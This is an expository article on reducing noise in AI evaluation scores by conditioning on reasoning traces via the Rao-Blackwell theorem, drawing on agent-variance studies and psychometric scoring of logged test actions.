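# Reducing noise in AI evaluations with reasoning traces and the Rao-Blackwell theorem

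## What an AI evaluation estimates and where its noise comes from

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results. Developers use the scores to compare models, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could do something dangerous. Most scores include very little information about how the system worked on the task. For example, a coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and rewrite its patch several times, but the evaluator records only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so scores built from these results are noisy. The noise is often as large as the difference between the two models being compared.

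The Rao-Blackwell theorem, a statistical result from the 1940s, gives a way to reduce this kind of noise. Replacing an estimate with its average given suitable further data keeps its mean the same and never increases its variance. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of human abilities, have used the theorem to score people more precisely from the logged steps of computer-based tests. Whether an AI system's recorded reasoning and actions can make its scores more precise in the same way depends partly on what the evaluator wants to estimate and partly on where the noise comes from.

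### Terms, with a small example

An item is one question or task in an evaluation. A run is one attempt by a system at one item, and its outcome is the score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The trace is everything the evaluator records between the start of the run and the outcome. It consists of the text the model writes while reasoning and the commands and tool calls the test environment logs.

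An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Suppose a system solves an item with probability 0.7, and an evaluator who does not know this runs the system on it five times. The obvious estimator is the fraction of runs that succeed. This fraction averages 0.7 over many repetitions, so its bias (its average value minus the true value) is zero. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is 0.7 × 0.3 / 5 = 0.042. Its standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.20.

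An alternative estimator adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing. It averages 0.643, a bias of −0.057, but its variance is only 0.021. Its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the plain fraction. But on an item with a true success rate of 0.02, the alternative averages 0.157, and its mean squared error is about five times that of the plain fraction. Which estimator is better depends on the evaluator's goal.

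### What the evaluator wants to know

An AI evaluation often estimates the success rate of a fixed system, meaning one model with one set of tools and settings. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates two versions of this rate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. More runs on the same questions can make the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy as small as one likes. But as Milletarì and Kundu stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), even perfect knowledge of how a system performs on those questions leaves its performance on all the others uncertain.

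Published intervals often cover only the score on a fixed set of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for three repetitions of one agent on a fixed task set. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) has an even narrower target, the score over one planned cohort of 4,400 runs, five on each of 880 coding tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that a fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a particular open problem in mathematics. In other cases, people care about the skill that the questions are meant to test.

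An evaluation can instead estimate latent ability, written θ, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from performance on many items. Two systems that each solve 60% of their items can differ in θ if one was given harder items. The estimator is a fitted model, which has its own assumptions.

Safety evaluations also estimate the rate of rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a system does something harmful in one run out of 10,000. After 1,000 runs there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no harm, and then both the plain fraction and the usual estimate of its standard error are zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an estimated error of zero does not establish a true probability of zero. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure gives an estimate of about one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate would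 take about a million runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a rule that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise enough, with a safeguard that samples more cautiously as measured performance nears zero. The safeguard avoids stopping too soon, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to observe a rare event. To estimate rare harms with fewer runs, an evaluator needs a method that also uses information from the runs in which the harm did not happen.

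### The split between items and within items

For success rates, the standard account of the noise comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose the evaluator draws n items at random from a large population and runs the system once on each. Write p for the system's success rate on an item and s for the outcome. Then

s = p + ε

where ε is the luck of that particular run. Luck averages to zero on every item, whatever the item's difficulty, so it is uncorrelated with p and the variances add:

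Var(s) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The term Var(p) is the between-item variance: some items are harder than others, and a different draw of items would have given a different score. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the within-item variance, the average over items of the variance of a 1-or-0 outcome. The score is the mean of n such outcomes, so its variance is this sum divided by n. If the system runs K times on each item, the luck partly averages out, while the choice of items stays as it was:

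Var(score) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n

Miller works through the case where success rates p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. The between-item variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Dividing the variance for K runs by the variance for one run gives (1 + 2/K)/3. This falls towards 1/3 as K grows, so repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

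| Runs per item | Variance relative to one run | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, same number of runs on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 4/9 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| no limit | 1/3 | 2.9 points | approaches 0 |

The same floor applies to anything an evaluator learns from inside a run. At best, a trace could reveal the system's exact success rate on that item, as token probabilities do for some multiple-choice questions. The evaluator would then average these rates instead of the outcomes, which would remove the within-item variance. The between-item variance would remain, because a run on one item holds no information about which other items the evaluator might have drawn. Under uniform difficulty, perfect use of traces on 100 items would give the same precision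 as running 300 items once, a large gain for agent tasks that take hours of computing.

The bound loosens when the aim is to compare two models on the same items. What matters then is the variance of the difference in scores, and much of the between-item part cancels, since models tend to find the same items hard. Take uniform difficulty for both models and a correlation of 0.5 between their success rates. The between-item part of the difference is 1/12, while the two within-item parts add up to 1/3, so four fifths of the variance is now within items. (Miller prints 1/9 for the between-item figure, which does not follow from the covariance of 1/24 given there. With 1/9 the share would be three quarters.)

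Across many model pairs, Wang found that the within-item part of the noise in a paired comparison is typically larger than the between-item part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone lets an evaluator detect a difference of about 8 points between typical models, and adding repeated runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Wang also observes that an agent evaluation yields one bit after a lot of work, and that smaller and harder evaluations will probably have to yield more information per question. Traces are the obvious place to look for that information.

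### How large the noise is for agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the within-item part of the noise for coding agents. Their items were the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, each a real issue from a software project with unit tests to decide success. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. This produced 60,000 traces, which they call trajectories.

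The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine passes per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Many published improvements are of that size and are based on a single pass.

Every pass used the same items, so none of this spread comes from the choice of items. The error is larger for a wider population of tasks, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of it. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the R2E-Gym scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 500 items, that implies a within-item variance of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, out of a total of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Roughly half the variance is therefore within items, and the standard error for the wider population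 is about 2.1 points. The true share could differ a good deal from half, because ten passes give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Wang shows that estimating item by item is far more precise than comparing whole-benchmark scores. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs each, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

Repeated attempts also show both kinds of variation. Given five attempts at each item, the same agent solved 52.9% of items at least once and 15.5% every time. If every item had the same 34.4% success rate, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. Both would be 34.4% if the agent always solved some items and never solved the rest.

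Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, where the model should in theory always choose the likeliest word. Rounding and batching on the hardware are enough to make runs differ. Where a low temperature does reduce the variance within items, it can increase the variance between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In an example from Miller, the success rates on true-or-false items are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, but at temperature 0 the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance disappears and the between-item variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding,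 where between-item noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-item noise at 0.8, with a similar total.

Runs diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word), about 0.5% of the way through. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens twice while planning a change to the web framework Django. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its patch in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as small differences cascading into different strategies. That is plausible, but they measured when the wording first differed, not when success became more or less likely, and two runs can phrase a thought differently and still do the same thing. Noise reduction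 depends on how early a trace begins to predict its outcome, which this measurement does not show.

Within-item noise also varies widely between items. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an item that the system solves half the time and close to zero for one it nearly always or nearly never solves. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, was run five times on a coding benchmark. Of 32 test points, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The traces from those 16 are the ones that could help reduce the noise.

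### Spending a budget of runs

Milletarì and Kundu extend the split to a hierarchy in which scenarios (such as retail or banking) contain items and items contain runs. The same formula applies at each level. In their simulated example of 20 items with 20 runs each, treating the 400 outcomes as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for the hierarchy gives 0.073, about 2.9 times as much. Adding more runs makes the underestimate worse, because the naive standard error keeps shrinking even though there are still only 20 items. Miller found a gap of similar size on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

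If the number of runs is fixed, it is better to spread them out. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, prove this for variants of an item, which in their case are rewrites of a code repository that leave its behaviour unchanged. Let σ² be the variance in success rate across variants and ν the average variance within one. With R runs in total and K on each variant, the estimated mean success rate has variance

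(Kσ² + ν) / R

The within-variant term depends only on the total number of runs, while the between-variant term grows with K, the number of runs per variant, so K = 1 is best. One run per variant also gives an unbiased estimate. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent once on each of 20 fresh variants of each of 54 tasks and 20 times on each original task, for a total of 17,280 runs. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 points on the rewritten code.

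The proof assumes that a new variant costs nothing, but a new item often costs something because someone has to write and check it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts the within-item variance in code evaluation at 0.28 times the between-item variance. At that ratio, repeated runs become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generation. Repeated runs, or perfect traces, could then remove only about 22% of the variance of a single model's score, compared with two thirds in the uniform case. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to items.

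An evaluator who runs every item once cannot tell how much of the noise lies between items and how much lies within them. With 1-or-0 outcomes, the two parts of the variance always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall success rate, so single runs look the same whatever the split. The evaluator needs repeated runs on at least some items to estimate the within-item noise, which is the part that traces can reduce.

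## The Rao-Blackwell theorem and what it promises

Suppose a coding agent settles on one of two plans early in its work on an item. It adopts a good plan with probability 0.4 and a bad plan with probability 0.6. The good plan succeeds 90% of the time, and the bad plan succeeds 10% of the time. The agent's success rate on the item is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436.

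The trace shows which plan the agent chose, but the outcome alone does not. If the evaluator also knew the two success rates, they could score every run with the good plan as 0.9 and every run with the bad plan as 0.1, regardless of the outcome. Each score is a conditional expectation, which here means the average outcome among runs that share a plan. The scores average 0.42, just as the outcomes do, but they vary less than ones and zeros. The Rao-Blackwell theorem generalises this method.

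### The theorem and its proof

Let S be an estimator and T some further data recorded with it. Write M for E[S | T], the average of S among cases with the same T. Then

E[M] = E[S]

Var(S) = Var(M) + E[Var(S | T)]

The first line holds because group averages, weighted by the size of the groups, give back the overall average. The second line is the law of total variance. To prove it, write μ for the mean of S and split the error of S in two:

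S − μ = (S − M) + (M − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging produces a cross term that contains the product (S − M)(M − μ). Among cases with the same T, M − μ is constant and S − M averages zero, so the cross term vanishes. Var(S) is therefore the average of (S − M)², which is the variance left inside the groups, plus the average of (M − μ)², which is Var(M), the variance of the group averages. The first term cannot be negative, so Var(M) is at most Var(S). The two variances are equal only when S does not vary inside any group, which means that T determines S.

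Miller's split of a score into item difficulty and chance variation between runs uses the same identity, with the item in place of T. Here both plans belong to a single item, so all of the 0.2436 is within-item variance, and the identity splits it further by plan. The variance between plans is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.1536, and the variance within each plan is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Recording the plan's success rate instead of the run's outcome removes the 0.09, or 37% of the variance. Over 100 runs, this lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 3.9 percentage points. Reaching the same standard error by recording outcomes would take about 159 runs.

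Rao and Blackwell found the theorem separately. Rao derived it in a few lines of *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters* (1945), a paper mostly about a lower limit on the variance of estimators. Blackwell proved it in *Conditional Expectation and Unbiased Sequential Estimation* (1947), using the same general fact about conditional expectations that makes the cross term above vanish.

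Other measures of error improve along with variance. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives the proof for any convex loss, meaning a penalty for which the penalty of an average is never more than the average of the penalties. Squared error and absolute error both qualify. A penalty based only on whether the estimate falls within some tolerance is not convex, and averaging can increase it. Suppose the true success rate is 0.9 and the evaluator wants an estimate within 0.15 of it. A single outcome is close enough only when it is 1, which happens 90% of the time. The average of two outcomes is close enough only when both are 1, which happens 81% of the time.

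### What "without bias" means

Textbooks often present the method as a way to cut variance without introducing bias. More precisely, M has the same mean as S, and therefore the same bias, if any. Only the variance part of the mean squared error falls.

Suppose the unit tests for the item above wrongly accept one failed patch in ten. The recorded success rate is then 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.478. Conditioning on the plan replaces the recorded outcomes with 0.91 for the good plan and 0.19 for the bad one, which average to 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.478. The estimate varies less, but its expected value is still 0.478 instead of the true success rate of 0.42.

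Rao called the requirement that estimates be unbiased "particularly defective", since it rules out slightly biased estimates that have much less variance, such as the one with the imaginary success and failure. But the theorem doesn't help us choose how much bias to accept, because applying it never changes the bias.

### Sufficient statistics and the coin

The proof doesn't limit what T can be, so T can even contain no information. All cases then fall into one group, M equals μ, and the variance of M is zero, the lowest possible value. But μ is the number the evaluator is trying to find, so conditioning is only useful when the evaluator can work out M without already knowing μ.

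In statistics, the standard way to ensure this is to condition on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter θ. Here θ can be any unknown parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads, and not necessarily a latent ability. A statistic T is sufficient for θ if the distribution of the full data given T does not depend on θ. Any average computed from that distribution then does not depend on θ either.

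Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with probability θ and is tossed n times. The first toss alone, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is an unbiased estimate of θ, but its variance is θ(1 − θ) however large n is. The improved estimate is the conditional expectation of the first toss given the number of heads. If three of five tosses are heads, ten orders are possible, and each has probability θ³(1 − θ)², so all ten are equally likely whatever θ is. Six of them begin with heads, so the conditional expectation is 6/10, or 3/5, which is the observed fraction of heads. In general it is t/n for t heads in n tosses, and the variance falls to θ(1 − θ)/n.

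Repeated runs of an AI system on one item are tosses of this kind if the evaluator records only their outcomes. The theorem yields the ordinary success fraction, and applying it again changes nothing. No unbiased estimator has a lower variance, because the success fraction already attains Rao's lower limit for n tosses, θ(1 − θ)/n. Hoel (1951), in *Conditional Expectation and the Efficiency of Estimates*, proved more generally that under certain regularity conditions only one unbiased estimate can be a function of the sufficient statistic, so Blackwell's method "merely yields a natural estimate".

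The natural estimate is less obvious when the number of runs depends on the results, which was the case Blackwell had in mind. Suppose an evaluator keeps running an item until the second success, on run N. The fraction 2/N is biased upwards because the evaluator always stops after a success. If the true rate is 0.1, the fraction averages about 0.165. The outcome of the first run is still unbiased, so it can serve as the starting estimator. Given N, the last run succeeded, and the other success is equally likely to be any of the N − 1 runs before it. The conditional expectation of the first run's outcome is therefore 1/(N − 1), which averages exactly 0.1.

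### Conditioning in simulation

Simulation researchers use the same name for something slightly different. They start with a known probability distribution and draw random samples to approximate an average under it that is too hard to calculate. Robert and Roberts (2021) point out in *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era* that this setting rarely has an unknown parameter, and so almost never has a sufficient statistic. With unlimited computing time, the best estimator would be the exact value.

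Researchers do know the distribution they are sampling from, and they can often do part of the calculation by hand. Suppose they draw pairs (X, Y) and want the mean of X. If there is a formula for E[X | Y], they can average it over the sampled values of Y and ignore the sampled values of X. For example, if X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then E[X | Y] = 0.5Y, which has a variance of only 0.25. Averaging 0.5Y instead of X therefore gives the same precision with a quarter as many samples and almost no extra arithmetic.

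Gelfand and Smith (1989), in *Sampling Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*, brought this idea into Bayesian statistics together with the Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws each unknown in turn given the current values of the others. They estimated the distribution of X by averaging its known conditional distributions, one for each sampled Y, instead of smoothing a histogram of the sampled X values. This estimate doesn't use the final X values, so the program need not draw them. According to Paxton, a common mapping method for mobile robots similarly samples possible paths of the robot and calculates the map exactly for each path.

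In 1996 George Casella and Christian Robert applied the idea to the random numbers used inside an algorithm. Casella (1996), in *Statistical Inference and Monte Carlo Algorithms*, explains it for accept-reject sampling. To sample from a difficult distribution, the program proposes values from an easier one and draws a random number to decide whether to keep each proposal. These random decisions add noise to the final average. The improved estimate keeps the proposals fixed and averages over all the ways the decisions could have gone. Each proposal receives a weight, so rejected proposals also count.

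In Casella's experiments with a gamma distribution, this lowered the mean squared error by 17 to 21% when the program accepted 90% of proposals, and by 53 to 62% when it accepted 30%. The gain is larger at 30% partly because the ordinary method then throws away about two thirds of the sample. The computation needed for the weights grows with the square of the number of proposals, but *A vanilla Rao-Blackwellization of Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (Douc and Robert, 2009) later presented a version that needs a fixed amount of computation for a related family of algorithms.

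### When conditioning makes an estimate worse

The theorem applies to the estimate as a whole, which is usually an average over many samples or runs. Replacing each term of the average with its own conditional expectation is safe when the terms are independent, because the variance of the average then depends only on the variances of the terms. When the terms are correlated, the replacement can remove a correlation that was reducing the noise.

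Let X be a fair coin flip, scored 0 or 1, and let a second variable be its opposite, 1 − X. Their average is always 0.5. If we replace X with its expected value, 0.5, and leave the second variable alone, the average becomes either 0.25 or 0.75. The variance of the average has risen from zero, even though neither term's variance has increased.

Casella ran into this problem with a shortcut that conditioned each proposal separately. At the 30% acceptance rate, the shortcut's mean squared error was 3.6 to 3.8 times that of the plain average. The accept-reject program stops after a set number of acceptances, which makes the proposals dependent on each other, and the separately calculated weights don't add up to a fixed total. Dividing the weights by their sum fixed this and cut the error by 54 to 62%, about as much as the full calculation did.

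Successive samples from a Markov chain, such as a Gibbs sampler, are also correlated. Liu, Wong and Kong proved in 1994 that conditioning always lowers the variance for the simplest Gibbs sampler, which has two blocks of unknowns. But Charles Geyer showed that it can raise the variance in other cases. Robert and Roberts quote his advice to drop the name "Rao-Blackwellized", since it suggests an optimality that these estimators may not have. Geyer preferred "averaging a conditional expectation", but that term never became common.

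For AI evaluations, the point matters when runs affect each other. Runs of a fixed system in freshly reset environments are independent, so an evaluator can condition them one at a time. Runs become dependent when agents share a memory or a workspace, or when the evaluation stops after a certain number of successes.

### Where a gain from traces can come from

An AI evaluation resembles both uses of the theorem. The evaluator can run the system again at will, as in a simulation, and may even know the exact probability of each token the system wrote. But no formula connects those probabilities to success on a long task, so the success rate is still unknown and has to be estimated from data.

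Using more of the trace does not necessarily help. If the trace includes the final patch, and the tests always return the same result for a given patch, then the full trace determines the outcome. The conditional expectation of the outcome given the trace is then 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which is the score the evaluator already had. To reduce noise by conditioning, the evaluator has to use only part of the information in the trace, such as its beginning or the choice of plan.

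Conditioning on T removes the randomness that remains once T is known, so the better T predicts the outcome, the less variance conditioning removes. If the good plan always succeeded and the bad plan always failed, replacing the outcome with its expected value given the plan would not reduce the variance at all. A highly predictive partial trace is still valuable because the evaluator can use it to estimate the outcome without completing the run.

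There is also the matter of where the two success rates come from. Suppose the evaluator does not know them and estimates them from the same runs. Out of 20 runs, 9 adopt the good plan and 8 of those succeed, while 11 adopt the bad plan and 1 succeeds. The estimated rates are 8/9 and 1/11, and averaging them over the runs gives

(9/20) × (8/9) + (11/20) × (1/11) = 9/20

This is the plain success fraction. The number of runs with each plan cancels, as it would for any number of plans or any finer sorting of the traces. The counts of each combination of plan and outcome are a sufficient statistic, and the success fraction is already a function of those counts. So if the traces and outcomes come from the same runs and the evaluator knows nothing else about how they are related, the success fraction is efficient.

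The evaluator therefore needs extra knowledge. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter on simulation, similarly attributes the largest gains to "exploiting specific features of a problem" rather than to generic methods. For traces, this knowledge can take three forms.

If the evaluator knows the plans' exact success probabilities, 90% and 10%, the 37% reduction follows directly. Knowing exact probabilities is most realistic when the only thing left to chance is a choice whose probabilities the model outputs, such as the letter it picks on a multiple-choice question. Predicted rates can be wrong, which biases the estimate in a way that more runs will not fix.

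Another is more data, in the form of additional traces or continuations. Suppose the evaluator has n complete runs and also starts many others, stopping each as soon as it has chosen a plan. If N runs in total have reached that point, the evaluator can estimate how often the agent picks each plan from all N, and the plans' success rates from the n complete ones. For large samples, the variance of the combined estimate is approximately

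0.1536/N + 0.09/n

With 100 complete runs and 300 stopped ones, the variance of the estimate is 0.00128, 47% less than the 0.00244 from the complete runs alone. Whether the stopped runs are worthwhile depends on how much of a run's compute is used before it chooses a plan. Continuations reduce the other term, the variance that arises after the plan is chosen. The evaluator restarts each run several times from that point and averages the results, which lowers the variance per original run from 0.2436 towards 0.1536.

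The last is a statistical model that rules out some of the ways the data could have turned out. In an example from Parmigiani, each run produces a numerical score, the scores follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator wants the share of runs that fall below a cutoff. The observed share is an unbiased estimate. But the average score is a sufficient statistic in this model, and conditioning the observed share on it gives a formula that uses how far every run was from the cutoff. In large samples, this lowers the variance by about 36% when half the runs fall below the cutoff, and by about 87% when the cutoff is two standard deviations below the mean and only 2.3% do. Nearly all of the information about the rare low scores then comes from ordinary scores, through the assumed normal distribution. If the real distribution has fatter tails, the estimate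 will be too low.

A statistical model can link items as well as runs. In a model of latent ability, the same θ governs a system's success on every item, so the way the system works on one item is evidence about θ, and a trace can add information that the outcomes do not contain. The psychometric work on logged steps relies on this kind of link.

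## How computer-based tests for people use logged steps

Many tests of people's skills now run on computers, which can record every click a person makes before answering. Most of these tests still score only the answer. Psychometricians have found a way to include the steps in the score without first deciding which steps are good. Their method builds on item response theory.

### Item response theory

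Item response theory is a family of models for the chance that a person of a given ability succeeds on a given item. The widely used two-parameter logistic model has the form

P(Y = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here Y is the outcome and θ is the person's latent ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of success, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The scale of θ is arbitrary, so psychometricians usually fix it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the people tested. On an item with b = 0, someone one standard deviation above the mean has a 73% chance of success if a = 1 and an 88% chance if a = 2. When a is 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model.

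To combine several items, the model assumes local independence, meaning that among people with the same θ, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. The probability of a set of outcomes is then the product of the separate probabilities.

To score a test, the psychometrician first estimates a and b for each item from everyone's outcomes. Then, for each person, they start with the distribution of abilities in the population, update it with that person's outcomes, and report the mean of the updated distribution. One item changes this estimate only a little. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, a correct answer to the item with a = 1 and b = 0 raises a person's estimate from 0 to 0.41, and a wrong answer lowers it to −0.41. Either answer reduces the variance from 1 to 0.83. Measuring someone precisely therefore takes many items, and an interactive item can take several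 minutes.

### What the PIAAC test records

The OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) surveys the skills of people aged 16 to 65. One part tests problem solving with digital tools, using 14 items set in simulated email programs, web browsers and spreadsheets.

In a published sample item, the screen lists links to five websites, and the test taker has to bookmark every site that requires neither registration nor a fee. Suppose someone opens the second link, clicks "Learn More", bookmarks the page and moves on. The cleaned log reads: Start, Click_W2, Click_Learn_More, Toolbar_Bookmark, Next, Next_OK. The outcome depends on which sites the person bookmarked, but the log also shows that this person never opened the other four sites.

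Raw logs are messier, as Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, a tutorial on PIAAC data. Each row holds an event type, a description and a time in milliseconds. Dragging one email into a folder can produce four rows, and a restart mid-item sets the clock back to zero. Researchers have to decide which rows count as actions, and their choices can affect the results. On an item about sorting replies to a party invitation, the median American test taker generated 33 events. After Park, Hwangbo and colleagues (2026) cleaned the American logs for *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions*, the median was 16 actions.

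Besides logging actions, researchers can collect process data by tracking eye movements, scanning brains or asking people to think aloud. The OECD's *The Uses of Process Data in PISA* (2023), a paper on its survey of school students, notes that thinking aloud could in principle reveal any thought process, if students can and will describe it. But these accounts are expensive to collect and hard to standardise, and *The Uses of Process Data in PISA* concludes that only logs are practical for large surveys. The scoring method below uses only logged actions.

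### A score from outcomes and steps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*, use the logs to refine ability estimates that come from outcomes.

Action sequences differ in length, so the method first turns each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. For each item, Zhang and colleagues measured how much every pair of sequences differed. They then placed the sequences as points in a space of perhaps 10 to 50 dimensions, with similar sequences close together. Each point's coordinates are the sequence's features, and they usually have no obvious meaning. They also added the item's outcome as a feature, which guarantees that the features determine the outcome.

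Now take one item, say item 1, and write

- Y for the outcome on item 1
- U for the ability estimate based on Y alone
- X for the features of the person's behaviour on all the other items
- F for the ability estimate based on the outcomes of the whole test

The next step is to predict U from behaviour on the other items:

T = E[U | X]

If item 1 is scored only as right or wrong, U has two possible values, and T is a rescaled probability of solving item 1. For the item with a = 1 and b = 0, suppose that people who behave like a given person elsewhere solve item 1 80% of the time. Then that person's T = 0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.25.

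This prediction must exclude behaviour on item 1 itself, because that behaviour determines Y and a regression that included it could just reproduce U. Behaviour on the other items can predict success on item 1 only through something that a person carries from item to item, which the method assumes is ability. Success on item 1 therefore serves as a noisy label for identifying the relevant features, so researchers don't have to specify, for example, that searching a spreadsheet is better than reading every row.

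The second prediction is the Rao-Blackwell step, which replaces the full-test estimate with its conditional expectation:

G = E[F | T, Y]

People with the same T and Y can still get different results on the other items, partly through luck. They all receive the same G, the average F for people with that T and Y, which removes that luck from their scores.

The method repeats both predictions with each item in turn as item 1, then averages the resulting values of G to get the final score. The exact conditional expectations are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by regression. They estimated T with ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, and G with an ordinary linear regression on T, Y and their product.

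Any improvement has to come from the logged steps, because the procedure would change nothing if the features contained only outcomes. In the two-parameter model, outcomes carry information about θ only through their sum weighted by a. T and Y together determine that sum, and the sum determines F, so G would equal F if the conditional expectations were exact.

### Three assumptions and the proof

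Zhang and colleagues prove, under three assumptions, that the new score's mean squared error is no larger than F's at every level of ability.

- **Monotonicity:** the average of U among people with ability θ, written m(θ), always rises with θ.
- **Local independence:** among people with the same θ, the outcome Y is independent of X. This is stronger than the usual assumption, because it covers behaviour on the other items as well as their outcomes.
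- **Exponential family:** the probability density of X at a given θ has the form exp{η(θ)W(X) − A(θ)} h(X), where η(θ) is monotone in θ. In this form, a single number W(X) carries everything that X says about θ.

The first half of the proof shows that T is a sufficient statistic for θ in the data X. Local independence comes in first. Once θ is fixed, X says nothing more about Y or U, so the average of U given both X and θ is just m(θ). It follows that

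T = E[m(θ) | X]

The exponential family assumption comes next. When we update our beliefs about θ after seeing X, the factor h(X) cancels, and only W(X) remains. T is therefore a function of W, say T = g(W). Differentiating the formula for this average gives

g′(w) = Cov(m(θ), η(θ) | W = w)

Because m increases with θ, this covariance is positive if η also increases with θ. Of any two people with different θ, the one with the higher θ then has both the higher m and the higher η. If η decreases with θ, the covariance is always negative. In either case g is strictly monotonic, so each value of T corresponds to exactly one value of W, and T keeps all the information about θ that W has. If m were constant, success on item 1 would be unrelated to ability, and T would be the same for everyone.

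The second half applies the Rao-Blackwell theorem. The features in X determine the outcomes on the other items, so X and Y together determine F. T is sufficient for X, and by local independence Y adds separate evidence, so the distribution of F given T and Y doesn't depend on θ. The regression for G can therefore pool people of every ability without harm. By the theorem, G has the same mean as F at each θ and no more variance. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so the guarantee still holds after averaging G over the items.

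Conditioning doesn't change the mean, so it doesn't change the bias of F either. Estimates that start from the population's spread of abilities are biased towards the middle. With the single item above, the estimate for a person whose true ability is 2 would average only 0.31. Longer tests reduce this bias.

The exponential family assumption is the hardest to defend as a literal description of mouse clicks. Zhang and colleagues present it as a technical framework that approximates many other models. They expect the method to help even when the assumptions fail, but the theorem doesn't apply then.

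### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated people whose true abilities they knew. They generated outcomes from the Rasch model. Each action sequence was a string of letters that began with A and ended with Z, and the person's ability, θ, affected the chance of moving from one letter to another. They fixed θ and then generated the outcomes and sequences separately, so local independence held by construction.

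One experiment used three-item tests and groups of 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people, with 100 replications for each group size. The process-based score always had a lower mean squared error than the outcome-based score with 1,000 or 2,000 people, but its error was higher in some replications with 200 or 500. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to exact conditional expectations rather than estimates. The first regression for each item had between 22 and 102 features, and 200 people are too few to estimate that many coefficients well.

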